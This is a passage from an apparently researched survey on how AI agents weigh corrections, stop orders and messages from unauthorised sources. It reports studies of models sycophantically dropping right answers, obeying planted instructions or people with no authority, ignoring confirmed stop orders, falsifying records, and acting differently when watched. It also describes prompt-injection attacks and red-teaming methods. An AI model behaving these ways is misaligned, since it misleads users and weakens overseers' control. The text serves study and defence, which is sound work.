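| 95% | 90% | 90% | 95% | 68% of disagreements |

If the overseer is very reliable, the agent would have to judge almost perfectly to do better than it would by simply deferring, but deference does harm when the agent itself is very reliable.

To judge a correction, the agent also needs new evidence, such as the address on each account. If it relies only on the belief that led it to the first account, it will never defer. An error will go unnoticed if it comes from a faulty customer record that both the agent and the employee relied on, because they will not disagree.

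### Stop orders

The example counts every wrong outcome equally. More generally, an agent should act on a correction if

p > F / (F + M)

where p is the probability that the correction is valid, F is the cost of acting on a mistaken one, and M is the cost of ignoring a valid one. If the two costs are equal, the threshold is 50%.

A wrongful stop usually causes only a delay. Suppose the delay does 2 units of harm and continuing against a valid stop order does 100. The agent should then stop if the probability that the order is valid is above 2/102, or about 2%, so it should stop even if it is 95% sure that the order is a mistake. As in the off-switch game, deference becomes less valuable as the overseer becomes less reliable, but she would have to be very unreliable before deferring to her stop orders was no longer worthwhile.

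Some stops cause harm, for instance when the agent has cancelled a customer's old hotel room but not yet booked the new one. Developers can avoid much of this by training agents to book the new room first, so that stopping at any point does little harm.

A stop order also might not include any claim the agent could check, because the employee may have reasons that aren't recorded in any database. It therefore seems sensible to train agents to examine corrections about facts, but to obey stop orders first and raise any objections afterwards.

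### How preference training produces sycophancy

Raters may prefer responses that agree with them, and a reward model that learns from their choices will then score agreement highly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens next. In the idealised form of RLHF, training changes the probability of each response y to a prompt x as follows:

π_new(y | x) ∝ π_old(y | x) · e^(β · r(x, y))

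Here r is the reward model's score and β measures how strongly training optimizes for it. Suppose a model agrees with a false objection in 20% of its responses, and the reward model scores every agreeing response one point above every other. With β = 1, agreement rises to 0.2e / (0.2e + 0.8), or 40%. With β = 2, it rises to 65%. A model that started at 1% would reach only 7% with β = 2, so a model that is already sure of its answer remains fairly unlikely to give in to a false objection.

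Real scores vary within each group of responses. Shapira and colleagues show that under weak training, sycophancy grows if agreeing with false claims scores higher on average than correcting them. Under strong training, a few agreeing responses with extremely high scores can matter more than the average. They propose penalising agreement just enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. In the example, a one-point penalty would keep agreement at 20%. But developers need to know which claims are false to apply the penalty, because penalising agreement with every correction would also discourage agents from accepting valid ones.

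The problem has sources other than preference training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models from five families at different stages of training. They measured the right answer's lead over a wrong one, using the log of the ratio of their probabilities, and how much a user's claim reduced that lead. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 90% and a wrong one 5%, the lead is ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.9, so a claim must reduce it by more than 2.9 to make the model prefer the wrong answer. A model can therefore change its answer less often after training because it starts with a larger lead, even if it gives the user's claim as much weight as before.

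Yao and colleagues found that deferring to claims in the prompt and backing down when challenged have different origins. Models that had only been pre-trained already deferred to claims, and a professor's claim moved them more than an unreliable person's. But when the user objected to an answer without naming an alternative, they mostly kept it. Every model with further training dropped its answers more often than the model it came from. This was true even of models given only supervised fine-tuning, so imitating helpful-looking dialogues may be enough to teach a model to back down.

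### How often models abandon right answers

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models reversed between 13% and 27.5% of their initially correct judgements when users made false claims. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reversed 18%. Just asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers.

In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a small Qwen model and a small Llama model gave up right answers about 42% and 43% of the time under pushback. When their first answer was wrong, the same pushback led them to the right one in only 12.5% and 14% of cases. This does not show that the models prefer errors, since a model that abandons a wrong answer may still have several other wrong answers to choose from. But for models like these, uninformative pushback does more harm than good unless most of their first answers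 are wrong.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, argue that a single sycophancy rate leaves out too much. They replayed conversations with eleven recent commercial models, with and without the user's objection, and counted only the difference. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini's rate of changing its verdict rose by 38 percentage points when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but by only 5 when the user mildly disputed the verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate rose by 13 points with the confident opinion and 22 with the mild dispute. Claude Opus 5's rate did not change with either. A developer who tests only one wording could therefore end up with an almost arbitrary ranking of the models.

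Huang and Zhang also found that the effects were about 40 points larger on questions where a model's own answers were divided. However, *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) reports that a model's initial confidence barely predicted which right answers it would abandon. The two studies used different tasks and different pressure. Yao and colleagues found that when the objection included an alternative answer, most models with further training gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

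Models can be very confident in the new answer after giving in. In the conformity study, models that flipped typically assigned their final answer a probability of about 0.92, up from 0.06 before the pressure. An employee who mistakenly corrects the travel agent and then asks how confident it is could therefore be falsely reassured.

### Training agents to resist and to accept

Developers could train models only to resist persuasion. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) compares this with training models only to accept persuasion and with training them to do both, which it calls persuasion-balanced training.

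They had two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, debate trivia questions for up to four turns. At each turn, the speaking model wrote several alternative replies from different instructions. It might argue from logic, emotion or credibility, or respond as someone easy or hard to persuade. The alternatives formed a tree of possible conversations, in which each reply received a score:

s(y) = correct(y) + Σ s(y′), summed over the replies y′ that follow y

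The first term is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 otherwise. A reply that says only "I disagree" gets 0 on this term, but it scores 2 overall if it leads to two correct replies later. Comparing alternative replies at the same point produced preference pairs, some of which favoured resisting a wrong claim and others accepting a right one.

For balanced training, the researchers used equal numbers of both. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred replies, then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the other without a separate reward model.

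The table shows results on new trivia dialogues. The first number in each cell is the percentage of the time the model kept a right answer when challenged with a wrong claim, and the second is the percentage of the time it switched from a wrong answer to the right one.

| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 / 66 | 27 / 59 | 55 / 62 |
| Accept only | 21 / 63 | 28 / 57 | 42 / 66 |
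| Resist only | 65 / 22 | 55 / 19 | 51 / 14 |
| Balanced | 53 / 59 | 62 / 60 | 80 / 69 |

Training only to resist made all three models reject most valid corrections. It also didn't help the largest model keep its right answers, apparently because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions. Training only to accept had little effect on the smaller models, which already gave in easily. Balanced training greatly improved resistance and lowered acceptance by at most a few points. The largest model improved at both resisting and accepting, although its training data came from much smaller models.

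On a separate test of misinformation, the 70B model adopted false claims 61% of the time before training, 23% after balanced training and 15% after training only to resist. Someone who looked only at that test might have chosen the model trained only to resist, which rejects 86% of valid corrections.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also paired the 70B model with an untrained 8B model. When neither model was trained, the pair was less accurate if the stronger model spoke first, because the weaker one could persuade it to abandon correct answers. The drop was 82% of the gap between the models' individual accuracies. When the stronger model had received balanced training, the drop was only about 18%.

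The researchers then asked what made a balanced model change its answer. They could predict its decision 96% of the time from the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident the other speaker sounded had no significant effect. Relying on these probabilities makes sense for trivia, but the travel agent can't work out from general knowledge which Anna Berg the employee meant. It would have to look the answer up or trust the employee.

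Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) tested the main successor, Holistic DPO, on Llama 3.1 8B in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*. A simulated user spent three turns arguing for the right answer if the model started with a wrong one, or for a wrong answer if it started with the right one. The questions covered academic knowledge and safety.

| Training | Knowledge: errors corrected | Knowledge: right answers lost | Safety: errors corrected | Safety: right answers lost |
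|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 96.7% | 71.7% | 94.2% |
| Instruction to be cautious | 98.6% | 94.8% | 87.3% | 81.1% |
| Resist only | 14.4% | 6.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Resist and accept | 89.4% | 73.5% | 70.3% | 14.0% |

The untrained model accepted almost any correction on knowledge questions. Balanced training worked well on safety questions, but on knowledge questions the model still gave up 70.3% of its right answers. That figure is uncertain because it comes from only about 52 questions. One likely reason for the difference is that the model had answered only 38% of the knowledge questions correctly to begin with, compared with 89% of the safety questions after training. Training can teach a model to use what it knows when somebody disagrees, but it can't easily add knowledge the model lacks.

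Larger models were affected too. GPT-4o lost 51% of its right answers on knowledge questions. Tan and colleagues write that it retained its correct stance in only 27% of cases, but that figure is its final accuracy on all questions, including those it got wrong at first.

Neither experiment involved tools. A version for agents might mix valid and mistaken corrections in a simulated booking system, let the agent look up the relevant facts, and reward the final state of the bookings. The share of corrections that are valid affects how readily the agent should accept one. Suppose the agent looks up a booking and finds a result that is three times as likely if its original choice was right as if the employee's correction is. If half of all corrections are valid, this one has a 25% chance of being valid, but if 90% are valid, the chance is still 75%. An agent trained on an equal mix could therefore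 reject too many corrections from an employee who is usually right.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues warn that resistance to persuasion could make models less controllable. This is another reason to keep stop orders out of the examples that reward resistance.

### Misleading feedback from tools

Looking things up helps only if the tool is reliable. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool for answering questions and checking claims. They varied only whether the tool returned accurate pages, misleading pages or no evidence. The questions came from HotpotQA, where each answer requires facts from several pages and is scored by how closely its words match the right one. The claims came from FEVER, where the task is to judge whether evidence supports a claim.

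| Task and model | Accurate feedback | No feedback | Misleading feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5 7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| FEVER, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 |

GPT-4o could answer many of the questions from memory, but it did far worse when the tool kept returning the wrong pages. In a small arithmetic test, Qwen's accuracy also fell, from 52% without feedback to 14% with a faulty calculator. FEVER has three possible verdicts, so scores of 3% and 11% are much worse than guessing. However, the agents did not necessarily believe false information each time. Many may have been overly cautious and replied that the evidence was insufficient, which would also lower their scores.

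When only the early feedback was misleading and later searches returned accurate pages, Qwen's score rose to 39.1, which restored about three quarters of the benefit of accurate feedback. GPT-4o withstood a single bad result much better than Qwen did, but not a continuous series of them. This suggests that one mistaken correction need not ruin a run, provided the agent keeps looking for evidence.

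Telling agents to be sceptical helped only a little. Zhang, Wan and colleagues also had them repeat searches to verify the results, but this often left them with only their own first guess. As in the training experiments, an agent benefits from rejecting bad feedback only if it has something better to rely on. The tested models are fairly old, and newer ones may be less likely to rely on irrelevant search results.

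### Discounting bad suggestions

Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*, trained agents to follow a partner's suggestion only when it helps the task. In one task, a group sees four cards marked U, S, 8 and 9 and has to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right choice is to turn over U and 9. An agent plans to turn over only U, and its partner suggests adding 8. The suggestion sounds reasonable but is useless, because the rule allows anything on the back of an even number.

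The method, Interruptible Collaborative Roleplayer, compares the agent's response with what the same model would do if a sentence in its prompt told it that the suggestion would not help. Training maximises

task reward − λ_H · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_CF)

KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. π is the agent's policy, π_ref is a reference model that the policy should stay close to, and π_CF is the agent's policy when it is told that the suggestion is useless. The last term penalises the agent for letting a suggestion change its behaviour, so it should do so only when the task reward makes up for the penalty.

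The penalty also discourages the agent from following good suggestions. Suppose the agent would turn over the 9 in 10% of cases if told that the advice was useless, and turning it over earns one point. If we ignore the reference model, the best policy with λ = 0.2 is to turn it over in 94% of cases. With λ = 1, the agent turns it over in only 23% of cases, so it ignores most of the good advice. If following the advice loses a point instead, an agent with λ = 0.2 should follow it in fewer than 0.1% of cases.

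Nath and Krishnaswamy report better task results and more agreement within the group than with standard training. They also prove that standard preference training generally produces a suboptimal partner, unless suggestions have no real influence or the reward fully captures their effect. So if the reward depends on the final bookings, and training includes both good and bad corrections, ordinary reinforcement learning might teach the agent to tell them apart without the extra term. For a stop order, the extra term would be harmful because it penalises the agent for letting the order change what it does.

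### How good are the overseers?

How much an agent should defer depends on how often its overseers are right. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) measured how often supervising models were right in a simulated online shop, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and send emails.

The supervisors saw each irreversible action before it happened and could replace one action per run. The researchers then let the agent continue five times from the replacement and five times from its original action, and counted only the difference in success. The supervisors watched 62 runs heading for failure and 25 heading for success, without knowing which were which.

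| Supervisor | Gain in success on failing runs | Interventions in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.5 points | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35.5 points | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 32.9 points | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.6 points | 3 of 25 |

All five supervisors intervened in nearly every failing run, but at least half of those runs still failed. The supervisors were much better at noticing that something was wrong than at choosing an action that fixed it. Some of the unsuccessful interventions may have corrected one mistake in a run that contained several. An agent would still do well to consider the objection separately from the proposed remedy, and to look for its own error even when the remedy seems wrong.

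Interventions in successful runs did almost no harm here, because the agents usually completed the task anyway. But false alarms would be more common in ordinary use, where most runs succeed. If 90 runs in 100 were going to succeed, GPT-6 Luna's rate of 8 in 25 would produce about 29 false alarms and 10 valid interventions, so an agent that learned from this supervisor would have good reason to doubt its corrections.

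A model that can explain a failure afterwards won't necessarily supervise well. GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections raised success by 45 points when it saw the complete run and knew the run had failed, but by 31 points when it supervised live. It tended to step in early and make the agent read another document, and the agent could still make its original mistake afterwards.

A supervisor can make a harmful correction even with hindsight. In one run, the agent's only error was a missing or incomplete email to the customer, but the supervisor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, instead changed a refund from 2.66 to 12.26 euros. None of the five continuations succeeded after this change, while three of five succeeded when the agent repeated its original action. The agent could not refuse the change, so the experiment measures the quality of corrections, not how well agents judge them. An agent able to check the amount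 against the refund policy would have been right to object.

### Interventions that disrupt the run

Vasudev and colleagues found that even an accurate critic can disrupt runs that were going well. *When the Governor Becomes the Disturbance* (Ziegler, 2026) shows how one disruption can turn into a lasting failure.

In these experiments, an agent had to find a file after receiving a wrong hint about its location. A supervising program discouraged or blocked repeated mistakes. Whenever it tightened control, it could make the agent's next tool call fail, with probability

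α · (increase in control)²

where α sets how disruptive supervision is. After an ordinary failed call, control rose by 0.75, so with α = 1 the chance of a further failure was 56%. The supervisor then remembered that failure as the agent's mistake and blocked every attempt to repeat the action, even when the action was correct.

A simple programmed agent that tended to repeat itself succeeded in 31% of runs without a supervisor, 88% with a harmless one, and 19% with a disruptive one (α = 2), so a disruptive supervisor was worse than none. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 83% with a harmless supervisor to 33% with a disruptive one, but Ziegler did not test it without a supervisor.

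The remedy was for the supervisor to intervene less often after it had caused failures. At the best setting, Gemini's success rate rose to 75%, and the programmed agent's rose to 40%. The programmed agent succeeded only 30% of the time when the supervisor intervened about as often but at random, so the timing of the interventions mattered. But Ziegler built the disruptions into the experiment, so the results don't show how often real supervision causes them. Ziegler also told the supervisor which failures it had caused, which a real supervisor would have to work out for itself.

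## Will it obey the wrong source?

A correction can also come from someone with no authority to give it, such as a hotel that emails an AI agent booking travel, or a colleague who isn't involved in the task. If the agent obeys such messages instead of treating them as information to check, anyone who can write to an inbox or a booking's notes can steer it.

### How a tool result can pass for an order

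The harness gives each part of the prompt a role label, which a model could in principle use to tell an overseer's message from a tool result. But Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models rely more on how a passage sounds than on its label.

Researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in the labels of each role and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from a model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only how the labels affect that activity. The researchers then applied it to passages whose style didn't match their label. In one model, the classifier scored text that sounded like a user but carried the tool label as 88% user and 9% tool. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

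An employee's corrections are usually short and blunt, and a colleague's note in a booking may sound the same. Even a model that always respected labels would face some hard cases, because the same tool result can be information in one conversation and an instruction in another, as *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out. For example, a note that the customer wants to cancel is only information when the employee has asked for a summary of the booking, but it is a reason to act when she has asked the agent to do whatever the customer requested.

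### Could training on corrections make this worse?

Some valid corrections, such as refused approvals and error messages, reach an agent through its tools. Training that rewards an agent for acting on these messages could also teach it to obey anything in a tool result that looks like an objection. No published experiment seems to test this, but a related one supports the inference.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution*, studied agents that keep learning from their users' feedback. During training, the user asked the agent to read a file, email or chat post and carry out the task described in it, then praised the agent when it did. In the test, the user asked only for the contents or a summary of new material, which contained similar tasks the user had not authorised. A program checked whether the agent carried them out.

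After reinforcement learning, the average rate of unauthorised actions rose from 1.2% to 18.5% for Qwen3.8-27B, from 7.2% to 46.5% for GPT-OSS-120B, and from 3.0% to 6.0% for Inkling-Small. The rates differed widely between the five tasks. One task, in which the planted text contained a request to message a colleague, accounts for almost all of Qwen's increase and all of Inkling-Small's.

In another version of the experiment, the agent's parameters stayed fixed, and a second model turned the feedback into written instructions for later tasks. Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in this version, using Qwen and files that contained a request to create another file.

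| Feedback behind the written instructions | Unauthorised tasks carried out |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Praise for carrying out tasks at the user's request | 35.8% |
| The same, plus praise for reading files that contained no task | 35.0% |
| The same, plus praise for leaving a task alone when the user had asked only for the contents | 5.8% |

Only the last kind of feedback showed the agent that its permission came from the user. Correction training could leave out the same lesson if every objection in it is genuine. Developers could teach that lesson by mixing genuine objections with planted ones that the agent should check or report but not obey. This kind of contrast worked for written instructions, though Wang and colleagues did not test it with reinforcement learning. Corrections also differ from extra tasks because the agent can often check whether an objection is true.

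A developer who measures only whether the agent does the requested work could miss the damage. With the written instructions, GPT-OSS-20B delivered the user's summary in 97.5% of runs on one task, up from 44.2%, but in 62.5% of runs it also added someone to a chat channel without permission.

### Training that ranks sources

Developers can train a model to prioritize instructions by their source. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues introduced such a ranking, the instruction hierarchy, which put the system message first, then the user's message, then tool results. According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), Wallace's team trained models to follow lower-ranking instructions that fit the higher-ranking ones, and to ignore requests for opposing or unrelated tasks. OpenAI later added a developer message between the system and user messages.

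Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule in terms of acceptable responses. Start with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and go through the roles from highest to lowest. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy role i's instructions, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose the system message forbids refunds above €500, the employee asks for a €300 refund, and a note in the booking tells the agent to refund €800 instead. The employee's request narrows the acceptable responses. The note has no effect, because no acceptable response satisfies it. But if the note also says to cancel the hire car, the formula alone would allow that, since the agent can refund €300 and cancel the car. Wallace and colleagues also trained models to ignore unrelated requests, which matters in cases like this.

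A mid-task correction from the employee conflicts with her own earlier message, which has the same rank. Guo and colleagues instructed a monitoring model that in such cases the later message supersedes the earlier one. Her "That's the wrong account" therefore overrides her original request but can't lift the limit on refunds. The ranking is less helpful for stop orders. If the developer's message tells the agent to finish every task, a user's order to stop ranks below it, so developers who want users to be able to stop the agent should say so explicitly.

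To train this ranking, Guo and colleagues at OpenAI wrote tasks that begin with a simple high-ranking rule, such as keeping a password secret or replying in a fixed format. A program checks whether the reply obeys the rule. During training, an attacking model tries several versions of a lower-ranking message meant to make the trained model break the rule, and revises them based on the results. The trained model is rewarded if it still obeys. Because the rules are easy to follow, a failure probably means that the model obeyed the wrong source, not that the task was too hard. Other tasks contain harmless requests that only look forbidden, and refusing these counts as a failure.

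The table shows the results for GPT-5 Mini, where higher is better in every row.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 tests of source ranking | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Prompt injection, OpenAI's own test | 44% | 100% |
| Prompt injection, CyberSecEval 2 | 88% | 91% |
| Harmless requests, similar to training | 79% | 100% |
| Harmless requests, from another test | 91% | 90% |
| Chat replies preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |

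The training helped against attacks it had not included, but the gain was much larger on OpenAI's own injection test than on CyberSecEval 2. A perfect score on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a model can resist attackers who adapt. In a separate trial, 127 people could earn a bounty for making the models break their rules. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks with the original model and 11.7% with the trained one. An attacking model that practised against the finished model became steadily more successful.

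Removing the harmless requests from training raised average robustness slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but lowered the score for handling harmless requests from 95.0% to 83.1% and helpfulness in safety tests from 77.3% to 61.3%. As with training a model only to resist persuasion, the worse model would have scored higher on a test of resistance alone.

None of these tests includes a valid correction in the middle of a task. A model trained to ignore lower-ranking messages might also ignore a genuine objection that arrives in a tool result. Researchers could find out only by measuring how often the model acts on such objections.

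Having only a few roles also doesn't distinguish enough people in a company. An employee, her manager and a colleague might all type into the same interface and all be labelled as the user. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes training data for five ranks, which form 10 pairs that can conflict. Twelve ranks would form 66 pairs. According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), models usually learn fewer than five fixed ranks, and it is unclear whether they can generalise to many more.

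### Agents that distrust their tools

Training a model to resist planted instructions can make it too cautious. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained this way sometimes stop before an authorised step because a tool result pointed to it. In one example, the user asks for a password change and tells the agent to complete it without further help. The original model retrieves the verification code with its tools and finishes the task, but the trained model stops and asks the user for the code. Such an agent might also leave a payment system's error to the employee, even when the error message explains how to fix it.

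To avoid this, Dhouib and colleagues have a frozen copy of the original model complete tasks that it has written itself, many of which depend on legitimate guidance from a tool. They add planted instructions to some of the tool results, then train the model to respond as the copy did without them. Training minimises

L = Σ KL(qᵢ ‖ pᵢ)

where qᵢ is the copy's set of probabilities for the next token after reading the clean record. pᵢ is the trained model's set after reading either the clean record or the one with planted text. The difference, KL, is zero when they match. The model learns to continue as if the planted text were absent, while the genuine guidance keeps its effect.

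On AgentDojo, a test with simulated email, banking and travel tools, this training cut the success rate of attacks on a Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0%. The model completed 80.5% of its tasks under attack, up from 64.0%, and its completion rate without an attack fell by one percentage point. An earlier method, SecAlign++, resisted attacks equally well but lowered that rate by seven points. Dhouib and colleagues consider only attacks written without reference to the defended model, so an attacker who adapts to the model might do better. Developers could use the same method against forged corrections, but the legitimate guidance would have to include real objections that arrive through tools.

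### Colleagues, friends and other agents

Agents obey ordinary people with no authority over the task more readily than they obey hidden instructions. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, gave 16 models everyday tasks in simulated apps. While working, an agent could come across a message from someone other than the user asking for a change. In one case, the user had chosen a new password and a contact suggested a different one.

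In runs that contained this kind of message from another person, a planted instruction and other hazards, agents obeyed that person in 46.2% of the runs where they read the message, and followed the planted instruction in 19.5% of the runs where they read it. The next table shows what agents did after reading the other person's message in runs that contained only that message. The remaining runs mostly failed for other reasons.

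| Model | Obeyed and reported success | Finished the user's task | Stopped and said so |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.4% | 65.0% | 1.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.2% | 42.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.9% | 31.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.5% | 28.5% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.4% | 22.4% | 1.0% |
| All 16 models | 53.1% | 30.2% | 1.7% |

A model's resistance to planted text is a poor guide to how it treats messages from people who have no say in the task. In the runs with all the hazards, Fable 5.1 followed the planted instruction 0.3% of the time but obeyed the other person 35.6% of the time. Whether that person was a relative, friend, roommate or colleague made little difference. Agents seem to have learned to be wary of suspicious text but not to check whether the sender has any say in the task.

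The experiment probably overstates the problem for agents that can ask questions, because its standing instructions barred them from asking anyone for confirmation. Some of the requests are also debatable. In a small trial on AgentDojo, a friend who had overpaid for dinner asked for the refund to go to their sister. A considerate person might agree, since it is the friend's money, although fraudsters make similar requests. Across ten tasks of this kind, three models acted on the other person's request in 24 to 34 of 40 runs and never followed AgentDojo's standard attack.

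Across the 16 models, those better at the tasks lost a larger share of their successes to these messages. They also read more of the messages, which may explain part of the difference. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models in 41,824 attacks with planted instructions and concludes that greater capability does not by itself make a model robust.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a less controlled trial, in which people who did not own the agents asked them to run commands, transfer data and retrieve private emails. The agents complied with most requests, refusing only those that looked overtly suspicious, and in one case disclosed 124 email records. Claims of rank are also effective. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) reports that compliance with a rule collapsed when a manager claimed to authorise an exemption. A real manager may have the right to do so, but the agent can't tell from the message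 alone whether the claim is true.

Other agents can also send false corrections. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025) found that malicious agents within a group generally manipulated the others more effectively than planted instructions did. If a company lets a supervising model correct its travel agent, an attacker who gains control of the supervisor can send corrections that the agent has good reason to trust.

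### Checking the sender outside the model

The harness, a program outside the model, can check who sent a correction. With a digital signature, the overseer's device uses a secret key to produce a code for each message, and the harness checks the code with a matching public key. Without the secret key, an attacker can't produce a valid code, however convincing the message sounds. Alternatively, the harness could accept corrections only through a separate channel that requires a login and that text from emails, web pages or bookings can't reach.

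A sound signature check does not get weaker with repetition, so its advantage over training grows with the number of attacks. In OpenAI's trial, people made the trained GPT-5 Mini break its rule in about 0.4% of attempts. If attempts succeed independently at that rate, an attacker who makes 250 of them has a 1 − 0.996²⁵⁰ ≈ 63% chance of at least one success.

But a signature shows only who sent a message, not whether the message is right. The signature should also cover the run and the time, or someone could reuse an old stop order in a new run. Anyone who steals a key can sign messages as its owner. The harness still needs a list of who may correct what, and that list can change during a task. For instance, the employee might hand her customers over to a colleague while the agent is working, and so lose the right to redirect it.

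*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tested changes of this kind. When the agents weren't told about the change, every model usually completed the task with an action that was no longer authorised. With a notice, the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models each did so at most once, and Gemma's count fell from 34 to 10. The notice helped Qwen less because it often issued the final action together with the preparation, before a notice could arrive. A protected path outside the model allowed no unauthorised actions, since it checked permission when the action was taken, using the same rule the researchers used for scoring.

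Confirming the sender also doesn't guarantee that the agent will obey. In shutdown tests by Biyani and colleagues, Qwen rarely used the signature check available to it before dismissing a request, and other agents confirmed that a stop order was genuine but kept working. It is safer for the harness to check every message itself and give the overseer's label only to those that pass. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that models trained to rank sources are influenced more by text with a privileged label, so the harness must apply that label correctly.

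| Method | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training that ranks sources | Resistance to planted text without changes to the tools | Persistent attackers, people who share a role, too much distrust |
| Signature or separate channel | Evidence of who sent the message | Mistaken corrections, stolen keys, agents that ignore genuine messages |
| Enforcement outside the model | Stops and limits that don't depend on the model | Harm through permitted actions, repairs that need judgement |

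When the employee writes "That's the wrong account", a harness can confirm that the message came from them and block further changes to that account. But the model still has to work out that the first Anna Berg needs her hotel room back.

### Signs of being graded or watched

An agent may also respond to cues that nobody intended as corrections, such as a file that mentions hidden tests or a sign that someone is logging the session. The agent can't learn what the employee wants from these cues, but it may use them to guess which behaviour will earn a reward.

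In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied how often models reason about grading or oversight that is not part of the scenario they are given. They examined a stage of o3's reinforcement learning that aimed to improve capabilities and came before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model said it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Broader reasoning about grading and oversight also increased, even in a test where reasoning length stayed about the same. More recent training runs showed a similar increase.

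Later training did not reliably remove this reasoning about the grader. On an impossible programming task, its frequency fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test of whether the model would falsify records, the reasoning fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model now behaves well for better reasons or has stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. Such reasoning seems to be rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal Codex conversations and 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

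An agent that practises on simulated interruptions could learn to recognise the simulation. It might then repair every booking carefully when a correction looks like a test, but apologise without repairing anything when a real employee objects. Nobody seems to have tested this for corrections, but *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning can widen the gap between watched and unwatched behaviour in models that already have certain traits.

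Developers could look for such a gap by sending the agent the same valid correction in matched runs, with and without signs of monitoring, and comparing how often it follows the correction. If it does so 90% of the time with the signs and 60% without them, a test that always includes them would overstate how often the agent accepts correction in unmonitored use by 30 percentage points. Training the agent not to mention the grader would be a poor remedy, because it might only learn to hide its reasoning about the grader.
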